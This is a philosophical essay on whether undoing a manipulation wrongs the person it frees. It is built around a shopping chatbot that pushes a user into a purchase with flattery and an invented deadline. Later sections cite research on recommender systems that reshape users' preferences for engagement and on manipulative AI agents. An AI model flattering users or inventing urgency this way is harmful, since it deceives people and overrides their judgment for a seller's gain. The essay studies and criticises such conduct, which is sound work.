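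If the chatbot's influence is like the first gust and the friend's is like the second, Mara's return to 30% isn't her own achievement. Prevention does better by this standard, because if her assistant had blocked the false countdown before she saw it, nothing would have pushed her judgment off course. But Enoch's television example shows that prevention can create a different problem, since hiding things from a person may reduce her sovereignty. The assistant could largely avoid that problem by telling Mara what it blocks.

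But a friend, unlike a gust of wind, can know what she is doing. Suppose two people are standing beside the range with powerful fans. After the first gust, one works out where Archie's aim would have sent the arrow and blows it back onto that line. If he had aimed a foot to the left of the target, it would have landed a foot to the left. The other wants him to hit the bullseye and blows the arrow there wherever he aimed it. If Archie aimed at the bullseye, both helpers produce the same hit, but his aim still explains where the arrow landed with the first helper and explains almost nothing with the second.

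A neutralizer resembles the first helper if it would have returned Mara to her own estimate, even if that had been 10% or 80%. A drug that removed only the added confidence would do this, and so would a waiting period long enough for the flattery to wear off. The friend's story would not, because it would have pushed Mara's estimate down regardless of what she had thought before. A friend who aims for 30% because she thinks it is the right estimate resembles the second helper, even if 30% was Mara's estimate too.

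So a neutralizer can be left out of the explanation of what Mara believes while still helping to explain why the manipulation failed. Enoch would not leave it out altogether, because he thinks an adequate full explanation must mention an effective nudge except in unusual contexts where everyone takes a lot of nudging for granted. Perhaps counter-nudges could become so common that we ignored them, as we ignore oxygen when explaining a fire. But it would be odd if Mara became more autonomous merely because people had gotten used to others steering her. Enoch suspects that only some contexts should count, but he isn't sure how to say which.

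Greene, in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, gives a reason to distrust our sense of which cause stands out in such cases. A poker player correctly judges that her opponent is bluffing and calls his bet with a 95% chance of winning. The next card is the one she feared, but the last card wins her the hand. Greene credits her skill, because her 95% chance already included wins like this one, though we are inclined to credit luck. In his view, the cause that stands out to us reflects how we make such judgments, and those judgments can be wrong.

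Greene proposes looking at what the person relied on. His archer shoots through a tunnel with two fans, each of which has a 10% chance of switching on. He knows the two fans would cancel each other out, so he shoots straight, which gives him an 82% chance of hitting the target: 81% that neither fan starts and 1% that both do. If both start and he hits, Greene thinks the hit is due to his skill, because he had allowed for that possibility. But if a dog catches the arrow and drops it on the target, the hit is not due to his skill, because archers aren't expected to allow for dogs.

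Greene's proposal is about luck and knowledge, but it suggests how Mara could get some credit for her return to 30%. Suppose she knows that salespeople easily sway her and counts on her skeptical friend to correct for it. Relying on a friend's judgment is an ordinary part of shopping sensibly, unlike relying on a dog in archery, so when the friend intervenes, Mara's own way of managing her weakness is working. If she has never thought about it, she is just lucky to have that friend. Enoch would probably still see a shortfall in the first case, as he does when he keeps his chocolate down the hall, but a smaller one.

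### A shortfall and a violation

Enoch distinguishes autonomy as a value, which makes a life better, from autonomy as a source of limits on what others may do. His account of nudging is mainly about autonomy as a value. A person can have less of something valuable without anyone having wronged her, so someone who is less than fully autonomous has not necessarily had her autonomy violated.

Treating every shortfall as something to eliminate would also have strange results. The cafeteria owner would have a reason to put the bacon at eye level, so that Enoch could take full credit for resisting it. Mara's friend would have a reason to say nothing and hope Mara saw through the flattery on her own. Enoch replies that autonomy is usually a by-product of pursuing other things and often shouldn't be anyone's aim. Even if the owner has some reason to tempt him, other reasons may outweigh it, including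 reasons based on his own autonomy. Engelen (2020) goes further, arguing that a realistic account of personal autonomy can relieve most worries that nudges undermine it.

Enoch suggests that whether a nudge is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. It is pro tanto wrong when their relationship includes a duty not to upset the other's autonomy in that way and to that extent. Partners planning a vacation usually have a duty not to bypass each other's reasoning entirely, but they don't have to keep a neutral expression when they raise the subject. Nudging yourself reduces your autonomy somewhat but is typically not wrong at all.

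If Mara and her friend have teased each other out of bad purchases for years, the friend may breach no duty by telling her a story about people laughing at a colleague. But friends also normally tell each other when someone has cheated them, and this friend did not tell Mara about the commission. If a stranger on a bus saw the order on Mara's phone and told her the same story, her autonomy would be just as incomplete, but the stranger would probably owe her less of an explanation.

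On Enoch's account, the restoration view is right that a counter-nudge need not wrong anyone, but it is mistaken if it implies that Mara has lost nothing by being nudged and not told. His account also supports the second-wrong view's claim that something is missing, but he denies that we owe everyone dealings on perfectly autonomous terms. He only sketches this part of his position and doesn't list the duties that particular relationships contain. A defender of the second-wrong view could therefore accept his whole account of what nudging does to autonomy and add a duty not to bypass people's reason, owed even to strangers on buses.

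## Does bypassing someone's reason wrong them even when it frees them?

The usual source for such a duty is Kant, who held that we must not treat people merely as means to our ends. A Kantian complaint against Mara's friend is about how she treated Mara in telling the story about the office, not how much autonomy Mara had afterward. Similarly, someone who reads your diary to find out what you want for your birthday has wronged you even if you love the present.

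### Three Kantian complaints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses three philosophers who develop Kant's idea in different ways. Their arguments all give Mara grounds for complaint against the company, but not all of them apply to a friend who only wants to undo what the company did.

Thomas Hill's version, a duty to reason with other people, is the broadest. The friend wasn't reasoning with Mara when she told her about the laughter, and drugging Mara or praising her skepticism wouldn't have been reasoning with her either. The friend's good motive doesn't change this. But it may matter whether she tried an open method first. If she had explained the commission twice and Mara had changed the subject both times, the friend would at least have started by reasoning with her, as Hill thinks she should.

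Claudia Mills complains that manipulators use reasons as causal levers. Her complaint also applies to the friend, who knew that the people laughing had no idea whether the supplement worked. But it doesn't cover every way of bypassing reason, because a friend who slipped Mara a drug to remove her added confidence would not be offering her any reason.

In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), quoted in the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator needs the victim's reasoning and turns it against her. The chatbot could not place the order itself, so it needed Mara to think about the deadline, conclude that she would lose something by waiting, and decide to buy. Renzo calls this a special form of using someone as a means, because the manipulator uses the victim's capacity to act for reasons, which Kant considers central to her humanity.

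The encyclopedia warns against following Kant too closely here, because he seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. If respecting Mara meant addressing only her intellect, her friend would disrespect her just by sounding worried while explaining the commission. A more plausible Kantian duty would let the friend express emotion along with her reasons, but not use emotion in place of them.

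### When the only aim is to undo an interference

Renzo also thinks that manipulating people toward a goal they already have imposes an end on them. Mara wants to be healthy, but on his view a friend who scares her off useless pills for the sake of her health still imposes an end on her.

The friend might reply that she had no end in mind for Mara. Whether this is true depends on what would have satisfied the friend. If she wanted Mara to cancel the order, or to return to exactly 30%, she had chosen an outcome for Mara, and Renzo's argument applies. But she may only have wanted the company's influence to stop. In that case, the friend would have been content if the influence had stopped and Mara had still bought the pills.

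Renzo could answer that even this friend imposes an end, because Mara may not want anyone to remove the company's influence on her beliefs. But this complaint is weaker than his original one, which is that a well-meaning manipulator leaves you no freedom to choose how to pursue your goals. A friend who only removes the company's influence gives Mara more of that freedom when she thinks about the pills. The only choice the friend takes from her is whether to have the influence removed.

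The method also matters, because Renzo objects even to getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The story about the office leads Mara to doubt the pills because strangers laughed, so Renzo can condemn it even if the friend only wanted to cancel the flattery. A drug that removed only the added confidence would neither give her a wrong reason nor use her deliberation, so anyone who thinks the friend would wrong Mara by drugging her must appeal to something else, such as Hill's duty or Mara's right to decide what goes into her body.

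Renzo's account therefore fits the second-wrong view poorly, because the wrong he describes is exploiting people's reason, not bypassing it. Hill's duty fits better, but it covers so much that it needs more defense.

Part of the Kantian objection to manipulation still applies when the aim is to free someone. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, lists several Kantian objections: manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. A friend who frees Mara from the company's influence may not deprive her of agency but can still insult her. When Mara learns that her friend knew about the commission and used ridicule instead of telling her, she may conclude that her friend thought she was too vain or too slow for an explanation. Sunstein also gives a welfarist objection that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are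 at stake. This objection is weaker against the friend, because the company had already displaced Mara's choice.

### Irving and Tonya

In the encyclopedia's example, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The case tests whether an influence can support someone's autonomy and still wrong her. We can suppose he convinces her that her friends will despise her if she goes back, when they would only be worried. To make this a case of neutralizing a prior manipulation, we can add that her partner has been messaging her that he can't eat or sleep without her.

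Irving's action seems justified, but it also seems that he should have used an open method if he could, such as discussing with Tonya her own reasons for leaving. We can explain these two judgments in three ways.

One view is that Irving wronged Tonya, but her safety outweighed the wrong. On this view, he is like someone who breaks a promise to save a life. He had a moral reason to look for another way, and he may owe it to Tonya to admit what he did once she is safe.

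Another answer is that Irving did nothing wrong, because manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy and he supported Tonya's. The encyclopedia describes this as biting the bullet, because it seems to leave no reason to prefer talking to her openly, but there may be other reasons. A talk would have reminded Tonya of arguments she could use the next time her partner wrote, whereas her fear of her friends' contempt will fade as soon as she sees how kind they are. The talk can be the better choice without the manipulation being wrong, just as you don't wrong someone by giving them a good book when you could have given them a better one.

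To test this answer, we have to suppose that the talk and the manipulation would keep Tonya away for equally long, leave her equally able to resist the next message, and have the same effect on her friendships. If Irving should still choose the talk, the effects cannot be the reason, and he would seem to wrong Tonya at least slightly by manipulating her. Many people would probably say he should choose the talk. But this is only modest evidence, because the effects are so rarely equal in real life that we may not be imagining them as equal.

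The remaining explanation is that the manipulation was pro tanto wrong because it reduced the person's autonomy in the short term, but a long-term gain in autonomy justified it on balance. According to the encyclopedia, this won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give that person more of it later.

This explanation also works less well for Mara than for Tonya. Tonya was still deciding for herself whether to go back, so she had some autonomy for Irving to interfere with. Mara's judgment about the supplement was already under the company's influence when the friend arrived. If the friend's remark ended that influence, it is hard to find even a short period in which the remark made her less autonomous. If the friend wronged her anyway, the reason must be something other than a temporary loss of autonomy.

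Irving has a defense that the friend lacks, because Tonya had made a decision and he helped her keep to it. Mara had never decided anything about the supplement. She had only a rough estimate, which she might have revised the next day. But if Tonya had calmly reconsidered and changed her mind, Irving would have lost this defense, because he would have been enforcing a decision that was no longer hers.

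### Which right the friend infringes

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) rejects an assumption she finds in most of this literature, that we can say what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. On her alternative, the Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it infringes some other right of the target's, specifically a right against interference. Making someone reason worse is therefore not enough to make manipulation wrong.

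Gibert argues from examples, several of which appear in a reply by Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties seem cheap. A lawyer picks an expert witness whom the jury will find charming. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he will take foolish risks. Each of them makes someone else's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, even pro tanto. She does think it would be wrong to unsettle a negotiating partner by bringing up sensitive information about him.

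On this account, we cannot tell whether the friend wronged Mara until we know which right the friend infringed. It could be one of several, depending on what the friend did.

| What the friend does | Right she may infringe | How she could avoid infringing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Mara think that the people who laughed knew about the supplement | A right not to be misled | Say that they knew nothing about it |
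| Hints at a humiliating secret that Mara once told her | A right to privacy | Leave the secret out |
| Puts a drug in Mara's tea | A right to control her own body | Ask first |
| Secretly cancels the order on Mara's phone | A right to decide how to spend her money | Leave the order alone |
| Makes Mara blush with a true story that misleads nobody | No obvious right | Not applicable |

Gibert's view conflicts with both sides of the dispute. In the first four rows, the company's misconduct does not excuse the friend. Mara still has a right to decide what goes into her tea, however much the chatbot flattered her, so restoring an earlier belief isn't enough to justify what the friend did. But in the last row, the friend bypasses Mara's reason without infringing any obvious right, so on the Reductive View she does nothing wrong.

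A right that protects Mara's thinking directly could fill the gap in the last row. People usually describe the right to mental autonomy as a right against significant interference with our minds without our consent. Ratoff's *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) analyzes it as the right to form attitudes in light of reasons. If Mara has this right, the friend infringes it even with the true story, because a blush gives her no reason to doubt the pill.

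But a right of this kind doesn't clearly rule out every way of neutralizing a manipulation. The company had already violated the right, and Mara's extra 40 points of confidence did not rest on reasons when the friend arrived. An influence that removed exactly those points would leave her with an attitude that did rest on reasons, so it is hard to see how it could infringe a right to have such attitudes. The right would rule out replacing the old influence with a new unreasoned one, but perhaps not removing the old one. Accepting this right would also bring Gibert close to the position she opposes, since the wrong would again lie in what the influence does to a person's reasoning.

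### Wrong by default

Parmer thinks the important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, meaning wrong simply because it is manipulation, unless something justifies it. He distinguishes two kinds of justification. In an exception, the person's claim still holds but something more important outweighs it, as when you break a promise to save many lives. In an exemption, the person has no such claim. For example, knocking people out is wrong by default, but a boxer has no claim against his opponent trying to do it. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron similarly holds that the presumption against manipulation is sometimes defeated and sometimes merely outweighed.

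Parmer uses this distinction to answer Gibert's examples. He points out that people object to many of these tactics. Judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and football players can be penalized for unsportsmanlike conduct. But even if the tactics are permissible, he argues, competitive conventions may exempt them because the conventions serve some common good, such as the pleasure of a game. The basketball player's opponent would then have given up his claim against manipulation by joining the game, but not his claims to privacy or safety. Parmer compares this to letting someone into your house, which doesn't permit them to smash the furniture.

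Gibert also describes a negotiator who plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, and she takes this to show that the negotiator did not wrong him even slightly. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. By taking hostages, he forfeited his claims against being manipulated and being locked up.

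Parmer also objects that people constantly complain of being manipulated. If Gibert is right, this complaint is never quite accurate, and she has to explain why so many people make the same mistake. In one of her cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and he doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation.

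The missing theory is a real gap, but the widespread complaints are weaker evidence than Parmer suggests. People who say that someone manipulated them usually say how, and they often describe a lie or a betrayed confidence. Gibert can accept those complaints as they stand. The harder cases for her are those in which the manipulation is the only thing left to complain about, and Mara's blush may be one.

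Renzo also replies to Gibert, in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). Free & Equal, which published the reply, describes it as defending a new version of the idea that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. According to NUS Law's announcement of an earlier talk with the same title, Renzo starts with an account of how autonomous agents should ideally exercise their agency, then describes manipulation as a distinctive interference with that process. This would explain what Molly and the chatbot have in common without a separate right for each case. But it would support the second-wrong view only partly, because an influence that repairs a person's reasoning would lack the feature that makes manipulation wrong.

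If Parmer is right about default wrongness, defenders of the restoration view need to show that undoing a manipulation is an exemption and not just an exception, because they think Mara has no complaint at all. But both of Parmer's exemptions depend on something the person has done. The hostage taker seized hostages and the boxer stepped into the ring, whereas Mara only trusted a chatbot. It would be perverse if she lost her claim against one person because someone else had cheated her.

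Defenders of the restoration view therefore need a new kind of exemption, based on what the influence does for the person influenced. We can test this by extending Parmer's example of the house. Suppose a burglar has broken into Mara's home and left a heater running next to the curtains. If she is away, a neighbor may climb in and turn it off. But if she is at home and awake, the neighbor should ring the bell. The burglary gives the neighbor a good reason to want the heater off, but it doesn't take away Mara's claim to decide who comes in. By analogy, a friend who could have told Mara about the commission has no exemption. The friend has a better case if Mara is too frightened or confused to follow an explanation and is about to do something she cannot undo.

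### The terms of a relationship

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. These terms vary, so the same words can wrong one person and not another. If Irving is Tonya's counselor, she has come to him for help in thinking clearly, and he fails to give it when he invents her friends' contempt. If he is her brother, she may expect him to exaggerate when he is frightened for her. For Enoch, too, whether a nudge is wrong depends on what people owe each other.

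Greenspan's view explains why an open method can matter more in some relationships than in others, which is hard to explain with the Kantian complaints or a list of rights. But some relationships have terrible terms. Even if Tonya's partner has taught her to expect guilt and pressure from him, he still wrongs her by using them. So the relevant terms must be those a relationship ought to have, and we need a further standard to identify them. A Kantian would suggest that every acceptable relationship includes some duty to reason with the other person.

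Greenspan also notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot act openly, particularly women in a subordinate position. People who try to undo manipulation may also be unable to act openly. If Tonya's teenage daughter still lives with the abusive partner, it may be dangerous for her to argue against him, because he could find out. She could make her mother feel guilty about going back without saying anything he could hold against her. Her method would be the same as Irving's, but it would be harsh to blame her for not being frank, because the partner has made frankness dangerous.

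### Three claims about bypassing

Much of the disagreement about Irving and the friend comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that bypassing a person's reason always lowers her autonomy, that it is always pro tanto wrong, and that it is always wrong all things considered.

Whether bypassing someone's reason lowers their autonomy depends on what it is compared with. A story that jolts Mara into reading the trials does more for her autonomy than silence, though perhaps less than an honest talk. Even a real loss of autonomy need not involve a wrong. Cheerful music from a neighbor's window may lead Mara to buy flowers without thinking it over, but the neighbor has not wronged her by playing it.

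Someone can hold that bypassing is always pro tanto wrong and still admit that Mara ended the evening more autonomous, because the claim concerns how her friend treated her. Hill's duty supports the claim directly. Its weak point is the word "always", since a playwright also works on the audience's emotions without giving them reasons, and hardly anyone thinks he wrongs them. Defenders would do better to say that bypassing is wrong by default. Mara would still have a complaint, because she had not joined a game or forfeited anything, and her friend could have told her about the commission.

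Almost nobody thinks that bypassing someone's reason is always wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia describes a variant case in which Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving manipulates her into revealing where it is. Condemning him would be as hard to accept as Kant's notorious view that it is always wrong to lie. But the case refutes only the strongest claim against bypassing. It leaves open whether an interrogator who could get the location honestly would have a moral reason to do so, and we can infer little from it about Mara, who has not threatened anyone.

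The second-wrong view requires only that bypassing someone's reason is a pro tanto wrong, one that its benefits can outweigh. Mara can therefore tell her friend that the story about the office did her good and was better than silence, and still ask for an apology.

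## What would the person have believed without the manipulation?

An apology would concern how the friend treated Mara, but the restoration view depends on what she would have believed without the manipulation. In the case so far, she would have been 30% confident, because the friend stepped in the same evening. Suppose instead that the friend first hears about the chatbot a month later, after Mara has read a sound new trial of the supplement that made her even more confident.

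### What Mara has learned since

Odds make it easier to separate the chatbot's effect from the trial's. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, or three chances that the supplement works for every seven that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies odds, so a result that is twice as likely when a supplement works as when it doesn't should double a person's odds, whatever they were before. The flattery and the false deadline also multiplied Mara's odds, by about 5.4, but they were not evidence that the supplement works.

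| Stage | Odds that the supplement works | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| After the chatbot | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| After the trial | 14 to 3 | 82% |
| After the trial, without the chatbot's effect | 6 to 7 | 46% |

If the friend brings Mara back to 30%, she removes the effect of the trial as well as the manipulation. Similarly, if a bank credits a customer with someone else's money and her salary then arrives, the bank should reverse only the wrong entry, because resetting the account to its old balance would take her salary too. Subtracting the 40 points that the chatbot added would leave Mara at 42%, which is too low, because the same push moves her fewer points when she is closer to certainty.

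The friend also has to know where Mara started. Suppose the friend wrongly remembers that Mara started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She will conclude that the chatbot multiplied Mara's odds by about 9.3, and dividing 14 to 3 by that number will give her 1 to 2, or 33%. Mara should be at 46%, so the friend's attempt to undo the distortion would introduce a new one of 13 points.

Asking Mara what she used to think may not help. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered some of people's answers to a questionnaire. When people didn't notice a change, 68% of their answers on a later memory questionnaire had moved toward the altered version. In all, 70% of these answers changed, compared with 19% of the answers the researchers had left alone. The comparison with Mara is loose because nobody altered a record of her views, but her memory of her old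 estimate may also have drifted toward 70%.

The calculation also assumes that Mara read the trial as she would have without the chatbot. But her reading may have been skewed by what opinion modelers call biased assimilation, which *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes as updating toward beliefs that fit the ones a person already has. If the flattery led Mara to triple her odds after the trial when she should have doubled them, she is now at 88%. Removing only the chatbot's original push leaves her at 56%, still ten points too high.

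### Evidence she met because of the manipulation

The chatbot may also have affected which trials Mara read. Suppose two equally sound trials came out that month, one that should double her odds and one that should halve them. Without the chatbot, she would have read both and stayed at 30%. But her purchase put her on the company's mailing list, and the company sent her only the favorable one. Removing the flattery and the deadline still leaves her at 46%, 16 points higher than she would have been if she had read both trials. The friend can correct this by showing her the other trial, without making her forget the first.

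Something similar seems to happen on social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move opinions back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. Whether or not such a feed manipulates anyone, it continued to influence what people read. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) calls this the hysteresis problem, and warns that we have no empirical reason to expect that removing an influence will reverse its effects.

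Evidence that Mara met because of the chatbot can also be good. Suppose that without the sale she would never have thought about the supplement again or read any trials. Her confidence without the manipulation would then have been 30%, but only because she would have known less. It would be perverse to undo what she learned from the trial for that reason. If someone lures you to a chemistry lecture with a false promise of free lunch, undoing the deception doesn't require making you forget the chemistry.

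Defenders of the restoration view should therefore ask what Mara would conclude, without the flattery and the deadline, from the sound evidence she now has and any that the manipulation hid from her. They should not try to work out how her life would have gone without the chatbot.

### Which belief to restore

That is only one possible baseline. To compare it with others, suppose Mara has read only the one favorable trial. Suppose also that a year ago a rival company spread false rumors that lowered her estimate from 50% to 30%, and that several larger trials, which she has never looked for, found that the supplement does very little.

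| Baseline | What the friend would have to correct | Mara's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier belief | Everything since the chatbot, including what she learned | 30% |
| The belief she would hold now without the chatbot's manipulation | The flattery and the deadline | 46% |
| The belief she would hold now free of all manipulation | The flattery, the deadline and the rumors | 67% |
| The belief she would reach on good reflection | All manipulation, and her own oversights | Perhaps 10% |

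A friend could describe any of these as giving Mara back her own judgment, yet they range from 10% to 67%.

Removing all manipulation seems to fit the idea of independence best, since the rumors put Mara under another company's control just as the flattery did. On historical accounts of autonomy, even her 30% was not fully her own. But the friend would then have to trace every advertisement and guilt trip that ever affected how Mara thinks about health, which she can't do. If the friend doesn't know about the rumors and removes only the chatbot's effect, she moves Mara from about 16 points above the clean estimate to about 21 points below it, because the two manipulations had been partly canceling each other out.

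This limits what a restorer can claim, though it doesn't refute the restoration view. The friend has undone what one company did to Mara, but she hasn't shown that Mara is now free of manipulation, or that her estimate is closer to what it would have been if nobody had ever manipulated her.

Good reflection is an attractive baseline because it would make Mara right about the pills. But she has never held the belief she would reach that way, so the friend can't return it to her. Mara would have reached 10% by reflecting even if the chatbot had never spoken to her, and the friend would have had the same reason to move her there. A friend who aims for 10% is therefore improving Mara's belief, and needs the same justification as someone who wants to improve the beliefs of a person nobody has manipulated. Accuracy may well be more valuable to Mara than restoration, but that doesn't support the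 claim that the friend takes nothing from her.

### The inner rational agent

Some behavioral economists hope to avoid this conclusion by treating the reflective judgment as something a person already has. Because people's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant, these economists try to work out what each person would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent or why its preferences should be consistent.

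In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it back. Students choosing between the same mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Receiving a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. Perfecting Joe's reasoning would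 then reveal no hidden preference that the cafeteria could respect.

*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* goes further and treats responses to context as an integral part of how people decide, so trying to recover a true preference by removing them "seems incoherent". Sugden (2022) argues in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that the concepts of true preference and bias have no empirical grounding. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* points out that a supposed true preference might exist undiscovered, or the person might not have constructed it yet. If Mara has not yet constructed her reflective judgment, nobody can restore it.

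These arguments are weaker against the second baseline, the belief Mara would hold now without the chatbot's manipulation. To use it, the friend has to imagine someone like Joe on an ordinary day, not SuperReasoner. She leaves Mara's limits and bad habits in place and removes only the manipulation. If Mara has always been too trusting of labels with leaves on them, she still will be after the restoration.

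Mara's estimate is also a belief about a fact, whereas the mug and the cake involve preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Prices rank these choices objectively, and whether the supplement works is likewise independent of what Mara thinks. But Infante and colleagues warn that judgments can also vary with context, and that people's satisfaction with their lives depends on what they are thinking about at the time. If the chatbot had also persuaded Mara that she felt more energetic, there might be no definite answer to how energetic she would otherwise have felt.

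Sometimes the person had no earlier judgment to restore. Suppose Mara had never thought about the difference between capsules and powder before the chatbot flattered her into choosing capsules. A friend who steers her to powder isn't restoring anything. The friend can at most cancel the chatbot's influence and let Mara choose again, knowing that her choice may depend on something as arbitrary as which jar is nearer.

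Hausman once disputed that nudging relied on an inner rational agent. In 2022 he conceded that his critics were right about the best-known defense of nudging and offered a different one. Policymakers can rely on rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse. A cafeteria that displays the fruit more prominently will probably help many customers, and those who want mousse can still take it.

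This answer may justify nudging, but as a way to improve a person's beliefs rather than restore them. "Don't spend much on unproven supplements" is a sensible rule of thumb, and it counts against Mara's order whether or not anyone flattered her. But because it applies to people in general, the friend can't use it to work out what Mara herself used to think.

Hausman does allow for restoring a choice that depended on a false belief. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want poison, so we can say what she would have preferred if she had known, without imagining her as wiser than she was. He contrasts her with Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of mousse and regrets it the next morning. Mary knew what she was eating, so it is much harder to say which of her preferences is the true one. Mara's belief that the offer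 ended that night is like Gertrude's belief about the wine. If Mara would have waited had she known the truth, correcting that belief shows us what she already wanted.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's criticism powerful and explores fundamentally rethinking the normative basis on which economists measure welfare. That would matter a great deal to someone designing a pension plan, but a friend who wants to undo the effect of one conversation needs less theory if Mara had a view before it.

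### Removing one influence from a world full of them

Sunstein objects more generally that no choice is free of influence. A cafeteria, for example, has to put the bacon somewhere. Enoch accepts the point and denies that there is any privileged baseline without nudges. If he is right, the friend may seem to have no baseline to return Mara to.

But the friend can remove the chatbot's effect without working out what Mara would believe if nothing had ever influenced her. The friend can leave in place Mara's upbringing, her disappointment with other remedies and her mood that evening. Similarly, once the bank knows that an entry is wrong, it can reverse it without working out what the customer's balance would be if no employer, shop or landlord had ever affected it.

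She then has to explain why the chatbot's influence is the wrong entry and Mara's mood isn't. Enoch points to the intention to steer Mara. That works for a salesperson who flatters on purpose, but perhaps not for a chatbot whose flattery nobody planned. Enoch also mentions philosophers who distinguish abnormal causes from normal ones that merely make an outcome possible. If "abnormal" meant "rare", a company could make its lies normal by telling more of them. It is better to ask what the company owed Mara, because a seller should not invent deadlines even if many other sellers do.

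Sunstein's objection applies more strongly to some influences than others. The chatbot could have left out the praise, so we know what its absence would look like. But the shop's search results have to appear in some order. If the company puts its most profitable supplement first, the friend can object, but she can't remove the ordering altogether. She has to choose another one, such as sorting by price or by the quality of the trials, and defend it on its merits. Undoing this kind of influence always involves deciding what would be better.

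### Estimating the missing history

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, raise the same problem, because a feed has to show something. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without a recommender system in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Ideally, they wanted to know how users' preferences would develop if they could see and absorb all the available content. No such users exist, so they used a feed of randomly chosen items instead and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

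Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how preferences would change under other feeds. A system that learned to maximize long-term engagement drove the users' preferences toward one narrow region. The researchers then penalized the system for choosing content that would have suited users less well under either of two baselines, their initial preferences and their preferences after a random feed. Its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the score for its content under the preferences users would have had after the random feed rose from −1.09 to 4.57.

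The researchers could check their estimates only because they had built the simulated users and knew their true preferences. They acknowledged that real people are more complicated and that the method might not carry over to them. A random feed removes the system's strategy but is still an influence, since the simulated users' preferences drifted as they used it.

Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them. They define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing, and admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They compare eight standards, three of which resemble baselines for Mara.

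Serving the person's initial preferences corresponds to restoring her earlier belief. Carroll and colleagues show the danger with the example of Bob, who would rather not see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. If Bob already believed when the system learned his preferences, a system following this standard would keep him a believer, and would even draw him back if he stopped believing. A friend who aims to restore Mara's earlier belief could likewise pull her back to 30% each time she began to see through the rival's rumors.

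Serving the preferences a person would have developed naturally is closer to asking what Mara would believe now without the chatbot. This doesn't hold her to her past beliefs, but it also doesn't help her do better than she would have done alone. Serving one privileged set of preferences corresponds to asking what she would believe after good reflection, and somebody has to choose that set. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their most careful standard allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer that to inaction, which in some of their examples rules out any action.

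More recent work measures or models effects on whole groups. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how an online debate would change under a chronological feed and finds that it would become less segregated, although the experiment on X found no effect on individual users' partisanship or hostility to the other side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked to an AI model with people who read a static card. Such a comparison can show how much more often beliefs changed in one group than in the other, but not what any one member would have believed.

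The difference matters because individuals vary so much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a manipulative AI agent. Those who received no warnings moved an average of 15 points toward the agent's goal on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of these people moved between 10 points away from the goal and 40 points toward it. Some of that spread probably comes from ordinary wavering. Even so, moving everyone back 15 points would leave most of the effect on a person who had moved 40 points toward the goal, and would push a person who had moved 10 points away from it even further from where she began.

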